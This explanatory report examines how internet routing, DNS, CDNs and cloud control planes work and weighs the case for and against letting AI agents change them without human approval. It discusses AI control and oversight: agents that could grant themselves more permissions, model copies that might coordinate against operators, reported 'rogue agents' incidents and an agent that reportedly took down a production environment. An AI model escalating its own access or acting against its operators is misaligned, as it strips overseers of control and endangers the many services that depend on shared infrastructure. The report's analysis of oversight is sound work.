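# Risks of One AI System Directly Controlling Internet Infrastructure

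## How internet infrastructure is controlled, and what control by one AI system would mean

The internet consists of many separate networks whose operators have agreed to exchange traffic under common protocols. Nobody runs all of it, but online services depend on a few kinds of shared systems. Routing carries traffic between networks. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Content delivery networks (CDNs) use servers in many places to answer requests on behalf of websites, and cloud companies rent out the computers that run much of the rest. Engineers operate all of these systems through software, and a short edit to the right configuration can move traffic between continents or take a website offline.

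Operators have begun to hand some of this work to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Most of these agents read logs and suggest repairs, but a few make changes themselves. The question here is what would happen if one AI system could change much of the shared infrastructure without a person approving each change. Supporters of AI operation argue that it would speed up repairs and help run networks that have grown too large for their staff to manage. Critics fear that an error could take effect everywhere, that whoever directs the system would have too much power, or that the system could work against its own operators. How much weight these arguments deserve depends on who can currently change which parts of the infrastructure, and through which software.

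### Control planes and data planes

Engineers divide most infrastructure into a control plane and a data plane. The terms come from routers, which pass packets of data from one link to the next. *Control planes and data planes*, from the documentation of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a router's control plane as creating and distributing the rules that its data plane follows to move packets. The other shared systems are divided the same way. Answering a DNS query or sending a stored image to a browser is data-plane work, while editing the DNS record or changing how long the CDN stores the image is control-plane work.

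AWS keeps its data planes deliberately simple. Its control planes combine workflows, business logic and databases, so they are statistically more likely to fail. When a control plane fails, rented machines that are already running can keep running, even if nobody can start a new one. An AI system's power over infrastructure would nevertheless come from the control plane. To redirect a country's traffic, it would need permission to change the routing rules, but it would not have to handle the packets itself.

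### Looking up the name

Suppose a reader in Lagos opens www.example.org, whose owner uses a CDN and rents servers from a cloud company. The browser first gets the site's numerical address from a resolver, a server usually run by the reader's internet provider. If the resolver has no recent answer in memory, it works down a hierarchy. The root servers direct it to the servers for .org, which direct it to the servers for example.org, which supply the address.

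ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the naming system, calls each level a zone, meaning an administrative division delegated by the level above. The power to make changes is divided by zone. Twelve organisations operate the root servers, under thirteen identities lettered A to M. One of the twelve, Verisign, also maintains the root zone under an agreement with ICANN, and cross-checks changes with ICANN and the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority before they go out. A registry operator runs .org. At the level below, the registrant holds the rights to the name, according to ICANN's *Domain Name Registration Process* (2023), and deals with the registry through a registrar, a company that processes registrations. In practice, anyone who can log in to the registrant's account can send the site's visitors somewhere else.

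A changed record does not take effect everywhere at once, because resolvers keep old answers for a period set by each record's "time to live". Cloudflare, which runs both a CDN and a DNS service, lets customers set this from 30 seconds (60 on cheaper plans) to one day, or use an automatic setting of 300 seconds, according to its *Time to Live (TTL)*. For sites behind its CDN, Cloudflare fixes the value at 300 seconds, so a new address should reach nearly everyone within five minutes.

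### Finding the route

Once the browser has an address, it can send packets, which may have to cross several networks. Network engineers call each of these networks an autonomous system, a term unrelated to AI. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006), the standard for routing between them, gives the classic definition of an autonomous system as a set of routers under a single technical administration. Autonomous systems use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach, grouped in blocks called prefixes.

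A network that holds a prefix announces it to its neighbours. A neighbour that adopts the route adds its own number to the path and passes the announcement on, so the route spreads from network to network. The network can take a route back by sending a withdrawal, announcing a replacement, or closing the connection to a neighbour, which cancels every route the two had exchanged over it. Engineers at each network decide what it will announce and which of its neighbours' announcements it will accept, and no central office approves an announcement before it spreads.

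No router holds a map of the whole internet either. *BGP Updates in 2025* (Huston, 2026) describes routing as a process of repeated local updates. Each router keeps a list of all reachable prefixes (about 1.2 million for IPv4, the older and larger address system) and the next hop towards each one. A changed route now takes 20 to 50 seconds on average to settle, and much of that is deliberate waiting. Rekhter and colleagues suggest that a router wait 30 seconds before sending a neighbour outside its own network a second update about the same destination. Huston thinks this pause is the most likely reason the volume of updates stays manageable.

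Withdrawing a route takes longer than announcing one. Asturiano, in *The Shape of a BGP Update*, followed a test prefix in February 2011 from 90 observation points around the world. All 90 had the new route within 38 seconds. When the prefix was withdrawn two hours later, its visibility took about two minutes to fall below 10%, and routers exchanged 503 messages, compared with 139 for the announcement. A router that receives a withdrawal cannot determine whether the origin is gone or only one path to it has broken, so it tries the alternatives first and passes them on to its neighbours. These measurements are old and cover only one prefix, but the mechanism has not changed, and it affects any plan to undo a bad routing change quickly.

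When two announcements overlap, routers follow the more specific one, which covers the smaller block of addresses. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, written as four numbers from 0 to 255. The number after the slash in a prefix is how many leading bits all its addresses share, so a larger number means a smaller block. A /22 leaves ten bits free and holds 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 addresses, a /24 holds 256, and a /25 holds 128.

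On 24 February 2008, this rule sent YouTube's traffic to Pakistan. Pakistan Telecom was trying to block the site and announced a small range of addresses inside YouTube's own. All three of YouTube's addresses at the time, including 208.65.153.238, were in that range. Pakistan Telecom's upstream provider, PCCW Global, passed the announcement on to the rest of the world. *YouTube Hijacking*, by RIPE NCC, the body that allocates internet addresses in Europe, reconstructs the sequence.

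| Time (UTC) | What happened | Addresses in the block | Where traffic for 208.65.153.238 went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 18:47 | YouTube announces 208.65.152.0/22 | 1,024 | YouTube |
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces 208.65.153.0/24 | 256 | Pakistan, wherever the route arrived |
| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same /24 | 256 | Some to each, partly by length of path |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces 208.65.153.0/25 and 208.65.153.128/25 | 128 each | YouTube, wherever these routes arrived |
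| 21:01 | PCCW Global withdraws the false /24 | 256 | YouTube |

The false route had spread as far as it ever would within two minutes. The repair took more than two hours, and YouTube's smaller blocks were only a partial remedy: in a later snapshot RIPE NCC found one of the /25s at 21 of its observation points, against 105 for the /24. YouTube's engineers could not delete the false route, since only Pakistan Telecom or a network that had relayed it could do that. A routing change can therefore reach well beyond the network whose engineers make it. The same would hold for an AI system with control of one well-connected network, up to the point where its neighbours filter what they accept. (Signed records of who may announce which prefix, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure or RPKI, now help them do so.)

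### The CDN and the cloud behind it

In this example the address from the DNS lookup belongs to the CDN, so the packets arrive at one of its servers, ideally near Lagos. Brookings' *How a global website outage underscores the importance* explains that a CDN copies a site's content to dozens of places so that users in Tokyo, Lagos and Paris each fetch it from close by. The site's owner can change the settings for that one site, such as its firewall rules. The CDN's own engineers can change the software and settings that all its customers share. The engineers' access matters far more here, because a single configuration fault at the CDN Fastly in June 2021 took the BBC, PayPal and the British government's website offline for about an hour.

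CDNs spread changes quickly because customers want them to, and a change made by an attacker or a faulty agent spreads just as fast. When Cloudflare published *Blue Light Special* some years ago, its customers were changing about 40 DNS records a second, and the company aimed to get each change to all its data centres within seconds. *We're Pushing User Experience Forward With Real-time Global Config Propagation* explains that the CDN company bunny.net rebuilt its system because it thought 10 to 30 seconds was too slow, and notes that changes on some older CDNs could take minutes or even hours.

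If the CDN server has no copy of the page, it forwards the request to the cloud service where the site runs. The site owner's staff start machines, create storage and set permissions there by sending commands to the cloud company's control plane. To start one virtual machine on AWS, the control plane finds a physical host with room, attaches a network interface and a disk, generates credentials and applies security rules. The site's owner can do this only within its own account, while the cloud company's engineers operate the control plane for all customers.

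Permissions are also part of the control plane. AWS's *Appendix A* lists creating a role, attaching a policy to it and changing a password among the control-plane actions of its access service. An AI agent with permission to do these things could give itself more permissions. To judge an agent's authority, an operator must therefore consider the permissions it could grant itself as well as those it already has.

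### What counts as control by one AI system

From here on, single-AI control means that one AI system has the credentials and the authority to change shared infrastructure without a person approving each change. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a control plane checks to determine who may give it commands. Authority is the operator's permission to use them. People may still set the system's goals and read its logs afterwards, but they have given up commit authority, the power to decide whether a particular change goes into effect.

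"One AI system" is the slippery part of the definition, and writers on the subject can easily mean different things by it.

A provider might put an agent system in charge of its own network or cloud. Even if many agents cooperate inside that system, this is single-AI control at the scale of one provider, because the agents all work under that provider's credentials and towards its goals. That scale may be large, since a big cloud company or CDN carries many other organisations' services. In principle, the provider can end the arrangement on its own by revoking the credentials.

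A vendor might instead sell the same agent product to several providers. Whether this amounts to single-AI control depends on where the agent runs and who holds the keys. If the vendor hosts the agent and the agent holds live credentials for all the customers, one system has commit authority across all of them, regardless of what their separate contracts say. If each customer runs its own installation with its own keys, the vendor influences them through software updates. This is slower, and a cautious customer can test or refuse an update.

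Copies of one model might also work for many independent operators. This is not single-AI control, because each operator directs its own copy and nobody can command them all. It still carries some of the same risk, because the copies share their training. They will tend to make the same mistakes in the same circumstances, and an input that misleads one may well mislead the rest. If the copies could also coordinate against their operators' wishes, they would be much closer to a single system, but the claim that they could do so needs separate evidence about how AI models behave.

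An AI agent that runs one of ten operators' networks can make that network unreachable by wrongly withdrawing all of its prefixes. A vendor's hosted agent with credentials for all ten could make them all unreachable in a minute or two, though the vendor might also be able to stop it with one action. If each operator runs a separate copy of the same model, no single command reaches more than one network. However, the same misleading alarm could still lead all ten copies to make the same mistake, and each operator's engineers would have to notice and intervene separately.

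### From reading to acting alone

How much an agent is allowed to do is separate from how many networks it can reach. Its authority can be divided into four levels. At the first, the agent can only read configurations, alarms and traffic figures. At the second, it can propose changes, which an engineer then carries out or discards. At the third, it holds the credentials to make changes itself, but the software blocks each change until a person approves it. At the fourth, it acts without approval. Single-AI control begins only at the fourth level, although an engineer who approves several hundred changes a day without reading them has in effect moved the agent from the third level to the fourth.

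Telecom operators use a different scale. TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, grades networks from Level 0 to Level 5. Its *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides running a network into five activities and assigns each to people, the system or both. The activities are awareness of what is happening, analysis of why, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision, and intent, which is the goal the other four serve.

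| Level | Name | What the system does | What people do | Nearest rung of the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operation | Helps with monitoring | All five activities | Read |
| 1 | Assisted operation | Shares execution and awareness; runs preset, repetitive subtasks | Analysis, decision and intent | Read, plus preset routines |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Executes by fixed rules; shares awareness and analysis | Decision and intent | Propose |
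| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Executes and monitors; shares analysis and decision | Intent, with a share in analysis and decision | Act after approval |
| 4 | High autonomy | Everything except setting the goal, which it shares | A share in intent | Act alone, in selected scenarios |
| 5 | Full autonomy | All five activities, in all scenarios | None of the five | Act alone everywhere |

The last column is only a rough match because the levels describe who does the work, while the ladder describes who has permission. A Level 2 system already makes changes without individual approval, but it follows rules that people wrote beforehand. Level 4 still leaves room for approval. The blueprint's target for fault management is to repair automatically whatever the system can fix remotely, with manual review "for certain ones", and to handle at least 90% of sub-scenarios automatically. Only the Level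 5 definition includes the domains of an operator's partners, so it is the only level that resembles control by a single AI across several providers.

### What a Level 4 label covers

Operators' announcements of "Level 4" are easy to misread because the label applies to a scenario, which TM Forum defines as one operation flow in one network domain. Fault management in the radio network that connects mobile phones is one example. TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025) lists other scenarios that can be assessed, including change management, network planning and energy efficiency. The table of levels gives applicability as "select scenarios" up to Level 4 and "all scenarios" only at Level 5.

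A genuine Level 4 validation can be narrow. The one held by Australia's NBN Co, the first in the country, covers service assurance for a single service in its fixed wireless network (Telecoms Tech News, 2026). An AI agent manages the effects of a weather condition that bends radio signals. It predicts the loss of quality, isolates the cause and carries out a fix with automatic rollback, and no person intervenes "in the standard operational flow". A single product can also score differently on different tasks. EANTC's *Release of the Autonomous Networks Level 4 Industry Blueprint* gives the test laboratory's results for a Huawei routing system as 4.0 for provisioning, 3.6 for fault management and 3.8 for optimisation.

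By June 2026 TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators. It still places most operators between Levels 2 and 3, and Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that 21% of respondents to its survey put their companies at Level 3 or above overall. These overall figures are compatible with the validations, because an operator with two validated scenarios may run everything else largely by hand. The overall figures are less reliable than the individual validations. An Accenture study cited by Fierce Network put 79% of telecom companies at Level 0 or 1, which is hard to reconcile with TM Forum's estimate, and TM Forum found its own evaluation tool too subjective and is revising it.

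No AI system has sole control of the internet today, and none is close to it. No one set of credentials would give a system that control, because thousands of separate organisations hold the keys to their own routers, zones and accounts. Within individual networks, too, people still commit most changes. Telecoms Tech News reported that the research firm TeckNexus, which follows 50 operators, found none that had removed the human reviewer from the handling of exceptions. *AI for Autonomous Networking* (Eckert and Clemm, 2026), a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, reports that operators mainly use agents to analyse anomalies and look for root causes. Operators very rarely let agents change network configuration directly, it explains, because a language model's output is heuristic and a mistaken fix could cause a larger problem than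 the one it was meant to solve. NBN Co is one of the few operators that let an agent change configuration directly.

Eckert and Clemm would rather have the model write ordinary automation software, test it in a simulated copy of the network, and install it on the routers once it passes. The model would then make no live decisions. This is sensible in one respect, because engineers can inspect and test a program in ways that they cannot inspect a language model. But it also makes the ladder harder to apply. A person might approve such a program once and leave it to make thousands of changes, which fits the description "acting after approval" only loosely.

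## The case for letting AI systems operate networks and clouds

Operators who don't let language models make live changes lose some speed, and the companies that build operations agents think this loss is becoming unacceptable. Malik (2026), an engineer in Microsoft's Azure networking group, makes the fullest case for this view in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*. Malik argues that a modern cloud, with millions of devices in hundreds of data centres, is outgrowing the engineers who repair it. The number of failures grows at least as fast as the number of devices, and no company can hire engineers at that rate. One failure can set off others within seconds, while an engineer needs minutes or hours to find the cause and repair it. The cause may lie several layers away from the symptom, and often only a few senior people know where to look.

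AI-written software adds to the work of operations teams. Microsoft teams now ship code so quickly that people alone cannot keep the company's systems running, according to *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026). AWS also says that incidents and monitoring data keep growing while operations teams stay the same size. If incidents rose by 40% a year and a team did not grow, each engineer would handle nearly twice as many after two years.

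Older automation helps only with failures that somebody foresaw. Many companies use the software Kubernetes to run applications across large groups of machines. Brendan Burns of Microsoft, who co-created it, told GeekWire that it repairs itself by fixed rules and cannot form a hypothesis. Such a rule can restart a crashed program, but restarting doesn't help if the program keeps crashing because a database elsewhere refuses its connections. An AI agent can read the logs, identify the database as a possible cause and check it, and it does this equally well at any hour.

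The oldest argument for letting AI systems operate networks and clouds is that people make mistakes. A mistaken announcement by Pakistan Telecom took YouTube offline in 2008, and *MeshAgent* (Zhou, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) cites a misconfiguration behind a major outage at Facebook. Malik expects agents to remove the variation that comes from tiredness, inexperience and time pressure. That is plausible, but famous outages don't show how often engineers make mistakes. To show that agents are safer, an operator would have to compare mistakes per change on the same kinds of work, and Malik gives no such figure for the engineers.

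The argument from speed also needs qualifying. Malik reports that the agents cut repairs from hours to minutes, but if failures cascade in seconds, an agent that takes minutes is too late to stop them. Fixed rules still have to handle the first seconds, though agents can save a lot of time afterwards. In 2008 YouTube took 80 minutes to announce a route that competed with the false one. A good agent might have saved most of that time, but not the next 54 minutes, when a full repair depended on another company withdrawing the false route.

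### Investigating and acting

Much of what vendors sell as autonomous operation is autonomous investigation. Microsoft's Azure Copilot Observability Agent gathers logs and measurements, identifies a likely cause and recommends a fix. A preview feature called "autonomous operations" lets it start work on an alert without a prompt. GeekWire reported that even with this feature, the agent will not restart a resource or change a configuration.

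AWS DevOps Agent also began without the ability to make changes. AWS (2026) made it generally available at the end of March, when it could investigate applications on AWS, in Azure and in customers' own data centres. It has been able to make changes since 25 August. AWS, which now calls the product AWS Ops Agent, says that the agent proposes the exact operation, the target and the steps for undoing it, and that "nothing runs until you approve". This puts it on the third rung, acting after approval.

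In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested the new ability within days. Takayama first deleted a firewall rule to cut an application off from its database. The agent found the fault and planned to restore the rule, but the product blocked the change because the operation was not on AWS's supported list. In a second test, private machines had lost internet access. The agent asked for approval to add a network route, Takayama approved it, and the application recovered. AWS bars some operations, including deleting resources, even when a person approves them. Its standard role for the agent also excludes most actions on the service that controls permissions, so the agent cannot simply grant itself more.

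The agent's reach has grown quickly, but the approval rule still applies. According to AWS's *Document history*, customers could connect all of an organisation's accounts from 19 November, and on 2 December AWS documented a preview of a networking specialist and repair plans that the agent runs one stage at a time.

Azure SRE Agent, which Microsoft made generally available in March 2026, can go further. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Customers choose how much the agent may do, from recommending an action (the second rung) to carrying out responses automatically within limits they set (the fourth).

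In November 2026 Microsoft added a preview of connectors that link its agent to AWS and Google Cloud. In Microsoft's example, a stock-keeping application runs on Azure but reads from a database at AWS. When the application starts returning errors, the agent can check its logs in Azure and then the database's measurements in AWS, where it takes on a role whose permissions the customer has set. A Google Cloud connection starts with read access. Microsoft presents the connectors as a way to investigate, but a customer can switch the Google Cloud one to write access, and the agent could then make any changes that the customer's permissions in Google Cloud allow. The version of the agent inside the Azure Container Apps website is read-only and asks permission before it looks at anything.

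### Verizon's 70 million changes, and agents on other networks

The products from AWS and Microsoft mostly work inside one customer's accounts. Agents that operate a carrier's network or a cloud provider's own equipment could affect many organisations at once. The best-known figure for such agents comes from Verizon. Constellation Research's *Verizon aims for autonomous network* (2026) credited AI agents and advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude, with a part in the more than 70 million configuration changes that Verizon's automation had made. If that were right, it would be a very large trial of language models on a live network.

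Verizon's chief technology officer, Yago Tenorio, described it differently in an interview for Fierce Network's *Verizon*. He said rule-based scripts had made the changes, with "no tokens in the loop" (tokens are the units of text that language models process). Seventy million changes a year is about two every second, too many for people to approve one at a time. The scripts act alone, but engineers decided beforehand what each script would do in which circumstances. The figure is good evidence that a large network can run on unattended changes, but almost no evidence about whether a language model would choose those changes well.

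Claude is used earlier in the process. In January 2026 Verizon expanded access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 500 developers to all 33,000 people in its technology division, and AI now writes more of the scripts. Verizon puts this code through the same checks as any other code. This is close to what Eckert and Clemm recommend, because the model makes no live decisions.

Verizon also wants agents that make live decisions. *Architecting autonomy* describes a pilot in which agents change configurations, reset equipment and open a ticket when a person is needed. A master agent that detects a fault can start others to trace it, and Verizon says the agents find and fix problems in under two minutes. It does not say how many changes they have made or how many it had to reverse. Tenorio's example is a simulated Manhattan outage, repaired in 90 seconds where the work took five to eight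 hours the year before.

Meta has used language models in network management for longer. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Confucius, a framework on which Meta's teams had built more than 60 applications in two years. Confucius breaks a job into steps, works out which must come first, and carries them out with Meta's existing management tools. Meta's established validation methods check the critical operations. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies Confucius as able to run approved workflows, with the authority to commit changes held outside the agent. The paper finds that in most other recent systems, too, the model gathers evidence and drafts the change, while separate controllers and checks determine whether it is made.

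Malik describes the clearest exception, a set of agents that repair routers, switches and other devices in the live network of a large cloud provider. One agent sorts incoming incidents, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the result and reverses the change if the device does not recover. Their authority depends on the type of failure. For an unfamiliar type, they only suggest a repair. As their record improves, the operator lets them act after approval, then with a review afterwards, and finally with nobody involved. After a run of failures, they return to a lower level of authority.

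Telecom operators can earn Level 4 certificates with any technology, so a certificate does not prove that a language model makes the decisions. T-Mobile has claimed "Level 4.5" for a new platform, but TM Forum's scale has no such level. China Mobile reports that faults and complaints took at least 30% less time to resolve after its operations centres reached Level 4. In Accenture's study, only 22% of operators expected to reach Level 4 by 2030.

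| System | What it can change | What chooses the change | Highest rung reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Copilot Observability Agent | Nothing | An engineer, on the model's advice | Propose |
| AWS Ops Agent | Resources in a customer's accounts | A language model | Act after approval |
| Confucius | Meta's network | A language model, within approved workflows | Act after approval |
| Azure SRE Agent | Customers' applications and Microsoft's own services | A language model | Act alone, if the owner allows it |
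| Verizon's scripts | Verizon's network | Fixed rules | Act alone |
| Verizon's pilot agents | Verizon's network | A language model | Act alone for some faults |
| Repair agents described by Malik | A cloud provider's network | A language model, following tested playbooks | Act alone for approved types of failure |
| Telecom systems at Level 4 | One operation flow in one domain | Varies | Act alone in selected scenarios |

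### What the vendors' numbers count

Nearly all the evidence that these agents work comes from the companies that make or run them. Microsoft has published the most, with figures for Azure SRE Agent in publications from *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* (vyomnagrani, 2025) to *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (Microsoft, 2026).

| Date | Source | Incidents | Engineering hours saved |
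|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | vyomnagrani | Not given | Over 20,000 in total |
| March 2026 | Microsoft | Over 35,000 mitigated | Over 20,000 a month |
| April 2026 | AbdulAziz | Over 35,000 handled autonomously in nine months | Over 50,000 in nine months |
| August 2026 | Microsoft | Over 1.5 million processed, up to 50% resolved without a person | Not given |

The figures for hours saved are hard to reconcile. At 20,000 hours a month, the agent would save 50,000 hours in two and a half months, so the March and April figures can both be right only if nearly all the saving came at the end of the nine months. Alternatively, somebody may have turned November's total into a monthly rate.

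The August figures show that use has spread from 1,300 agents in March to more than 3,000 internal services. They do not show that the agent mitigates forty times as many incidents as before, because "processed" covers far more than "mitigated". Microsoft gives a maximum of "up to 50%" but no average, and it does not say how many of the resolved incidents involved a change to a running system. An engineer quoted by AbdulAziz praises the agent for handling quota requests, which is useful but much less risky than editing a route.

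AbdulAziz's most dramatic comparison concerns Azure App Service, which hosts customers' websites. Its team cut the time to mitigate an incident from an average of 40.5 hours, when people worked alone, to 3 minutes, a factor of about 800. AbdulAziz does not say whether the two sets of incidents were alike. If the agent handles the routine ones, a few very long cases could account for much of the human average.

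Malik's results have a similar limit. The agents resolve more than 90% of incidents alone, but only for well-understood types of failure, and Malik acknowledges that the system doesn't handle every type. They take a needless action in under 5% of cases, which is hard to judge without knowing the total. In 100,000 repairs, it could mean up to 5,000 unnecessary changes to live equipment. Malik says that none of these actions visibly affected a customer and that there were no critical incidents. These are the most encouraging safety claims from any of the operators, but they would be more convincing with the raw counts and an outside check.

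The AWS figures mainly concern diagnosis. InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* quotes a developer who cites preview results of up to 75% faster repairs and correct root causes in 94% of cases. Among customers quoted by AWS, Western Governors University said one incident took 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours, and the restaurant software company Zenchef traced a fault in 20 to 30 minutes instead of one to two hours. The InfoQ article also reports developers' doubts about who is accountable when the agent is wrong. One asked whether this was the agent that had brought down a production environment the month before, apparently meaning Kiro, a different Amazon agent.

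Achieving those savings required only read access. At Zenchef, the agent found a coding error and staff passed the finding to the engineer responsible. A wrong diagnosis would have wasted some of the engineer's time, whereas an agent acting alone on the same diagnosis could cause a second fault. The published evidence is therefore much stronger for letting agents investigate than for letting them commit changes. The evidence for letting them commit changes consists of Malik's percentages, Microsoft's ceiling of 50% and Verizon's pilot. Microsoft's announcements do not include the number of changes that failed, that engineers had to undo or that made an outage worse.

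### Why a few agent products could spread widely

An agent that can see only half of a system will miss problems that start in the other half. A Capital One engineer quoted by AWS says that a single customer login touches hundreds of components run by many different teams. United Airlines has more than 500 AWS accounts as well as equipment outside AWS. Customers like these have good reason to connect everything to one agent, and vendors compete on how much their agents can reach. Burns told GeekWire that Microsoft's advantage is breadth, since it often hosts a customer's source code on GitHub and runs the finished application on Azure. The AWS and Microsoft agents can now each investigate applications in the other company's cloud.

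Popular products also improve faster. Users, partners and AWS's own staff have contributed more than 100 tools for AWS Ops Agent, while a smaller rival would have to build its own or attract contributors. Companies short of operations engineers have the most to gain from an agent, but they are unlikely to have people free to write one from scratch.

The market is still crowded, with Datadog, Dynatrace, Splunk, New Relic, Grafana and many startups selling or developing similar agents. Tenorio thinks that network operators should build these systems themselves. Verizon has kept its design open to models from several suppliers, but much of Verizon's current work runs on Claude. Other operators could also build their own agents, each with its own keys, and still depend on the same few models.

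A widely sold AI product is also some way from single-AI control. AWS requires someone at the customer to approve every change, and issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation. Azure SRE Agent would come closer if many customers let it act without approval. It could then make changes at thousands of organisations, but only within the permissions each one granted.

### Keeping a person in charge

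Few of the advocates want to remove people altogether. AbdulAziz says that close human oversight proved critical at Microsoft. Verizon told analysts that it limits what its agents may touch and insists on being able to reverse their changes. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, presented a strategy for limiting and observing agents at the company's annual conference in December 2026, after a year of incidents with "rogue agents", according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*. The IETF's *LLM4Net* (2026), a draft and not an adopted standard, makes the technical case for human approval. It explains that a model's recommendation can be correctly written and still be dangerous if the model relied on out-of-date measurements.

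Requiring human approval is hard to reconcile with the argument from scale, however. If there are too few engineers to diagnose every fault, there will soon be too few to judge every proposed repair. Suppose agents took over the 190,000 changes a day that Verizon's scripts now make, and an engineer spent 30 seconds on each. Verizon would need about 200 people working eight-hour days and doing nothing else, and 30 seconds is too short for a proper review. Verizon's stated goal is also to remove people from this step, with an autonomous system that carries out a solution "completely out of the human loop".

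Vendors are already looking for something to replace approval. A Microsoft security post is titled "Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment." Malik proposes that people approve types of repair instead of individual repairs, and withdraw permission when results get worse. This would keep the workload manageable, and it may be safer than asking tired engineers to click through hundreds of requests. But the engineers would give up commit authority over every repair of an approved type, and would learn of a particular change only by checking the logs afterwards.

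## The objection that one operator's error would reach everything at once

The most familiar objection to single-AI control is that a bad change would go everywhere before anyone read the logs. Engineers who find a bad change in the logs can still undo it, and it may have done little harm if it affected only one router. Engineers usually protect against a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops everything that depends on it, by adding a spare. Spares are little help against a central operator's mistakes, because they all carry out that operator's instructions.

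The objection is based on how large providers build their control planes. A provider keeps one authoritative record of how its network should be set up, often called the source of truth, so that thousands of servers do not use conflicting settings. Software then copies each edit to all of them almost immediately. A new DNS record or security rule reaches 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds, according to *Code Orange* (2025), the company's repair plan after two large outages. Other services depend on those servers, so a mistake in one product can stop another that seems unrelated. Thousands of customers also share the same servers, so they lose service together.

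Copying changes quickly across a network lets a provider block a new attack before it does much damage, but it spreads mistakes just as fast. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much is affected when one change or component fails. A bad edit to the source of truth, the master record from which settings are copied, can affect the whole network.

### Why spare servers do not help

Suppose a server is out of action 1% of the time. If two such servers fail independently, both are down for 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. A third server cuts that to about 30 seconds. Now suppose that all of them take their settings from one source, and that for 0.1% of the time those settings are bad enough to stop any server that loads them. The share of time when no server works is then

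c + (1 − c)p<sup>n</sup>

where n is the number of servers, p is the share of time each is down for reasons of its own, and c is the share of time the common settings are bad. With two servers the total is about 9.6 hours a year. With three it is just under 8.8 hours, and with a hundred it is still just under 8.8 hours, because no number of spares can bring the total below c. Failures that share a cause in this way are called correlated failures.

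Spares protect against the failures engineers bought them for, such as physical damage at one site. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes how customers moved their work to other Amazon sites when drones hit AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Unlike a drone strike, a bad setting can stop servers in both Bahrain and Ireland.

A faulty update can also take out a server and its spare in turn. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a failure on 30 September 2026 among the gateways that connect customers' own networks to Azure. These gateways run in redundant sets, and Microsoft updates the gateways in each set one at a time. When a temporary pause on updates expired, many updates resumed at once across many regions and overloaded the control plane from which restarting gateways fetch their routes. The update software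 marked each gateway healthy before it had its routes back, then moved on to the next. Some customers had no working gateway for about 30 minutes, until the gateways switched to locally stored copies of their last good configuration.

### Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026

Some Cloudflare customers own blocks of internet addresses (prefixes) and have Cloudflare announce them over BGP through its Bring Your Own IP service. In February 2026 these customers had 4,306 prefixes on Cloudflare's network. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the record of these prefixes is accessed through software called the Addressing API, and that any change to the record takes effect across the global network immediately.

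When a customer wanted to remove a prefix, a Cloudflare engineer did it by hand, which the company considered risky because the work took place so close to the live system. After its outages in November and December 2025, Cloudflare had begun a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", partly to replace such manual steps with safe, automated ones. Engineers therefore wrote a task that would regularly query the API for prefixes awaiting deletion and delete them.

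The task's request included the parameter "pending_delete" but gave it no value. The API was written to return the short list of prefixes awaiting deletion only if the parameter had a value. Because it was empty, the API returned every customer prefix. The task treated all of them as queued for deletion and started deleting them. It also deleted service bindings, the settings that connect a prefix to a particular Cloudflare product.

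| Time (UTC) | What happened | Customer prefixes down |
|---|---|---|
| 17:46 | Cloudflare finishes releasing the software that contains the task | 0 |
| 17:56 | The task starts deleting | 0 |
| 18:13 | Cloudflare staff start looking into failures on one of the company's own websites | About 370 |
| 18:21 | Cloudflare pages the team that runs the Addressing API | About 550 |
| 18:46 | An engineer stops the task | About 1,100 |
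| 19:19 | Customers begin restoring their own prefixes from Cloudflare's dashboard | Falling |
| 20:30 | Engineers finish restoring prefixes whose bindings survived | About 300 |
| 23:03 | Engineers finish restoring the rest | 0 |

The figures for 18:13 and 18:21 assume that the task deleted prefixes at a steady rate of 22 a minute. At that rate it would have deleted all 4,306 in about three and a quarter hours. Most customers were spared because the task deleted the prefixes one at a time and an engineer stopped it a quarter of the way through. If it had sent the whole list as a single command, it would probably have deleted every prefix before anyone at Cloudflare started investigating.

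Undoing the damage took about five times as long as causing it. (Tuber and Trumic say the whole incident lasted six hours and seven minutes, but their timeline, from 17:56 to 23:03, is an hour shorter.) Customers who had lost only their announcements could switch them back on from the dashboard, but for those who had also lost all their bindings, Cloudflare had to send a new configuration to every machine at the edge of its network before their prefixes would work. Engineers had no quick way to return to the previous state, because one database held both the settings that customers had chosen and the ones in live use. Customers also might not have recognised Cloudflare as the source of the fault, according to an analysis by the monitoring company ThousandEyes that Haranas cites.

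The faulty code had been in Cloudflare's codebase for 15 days before its release. Cloudflare's tests missed the fault because they focused on the steps a customer would take when using the API, and those steps worked. Tuber and Trumic say the tests did not cover a task that changes customers' data on its own, "without explicit input". An AI agent on the fourth rung, which acts without approval, also fits that description. Cloudflare was still building the gradual rollouts that would have limited such a task, so it had removed the person from a risky step before the safeguards meant to replace that person were ready.

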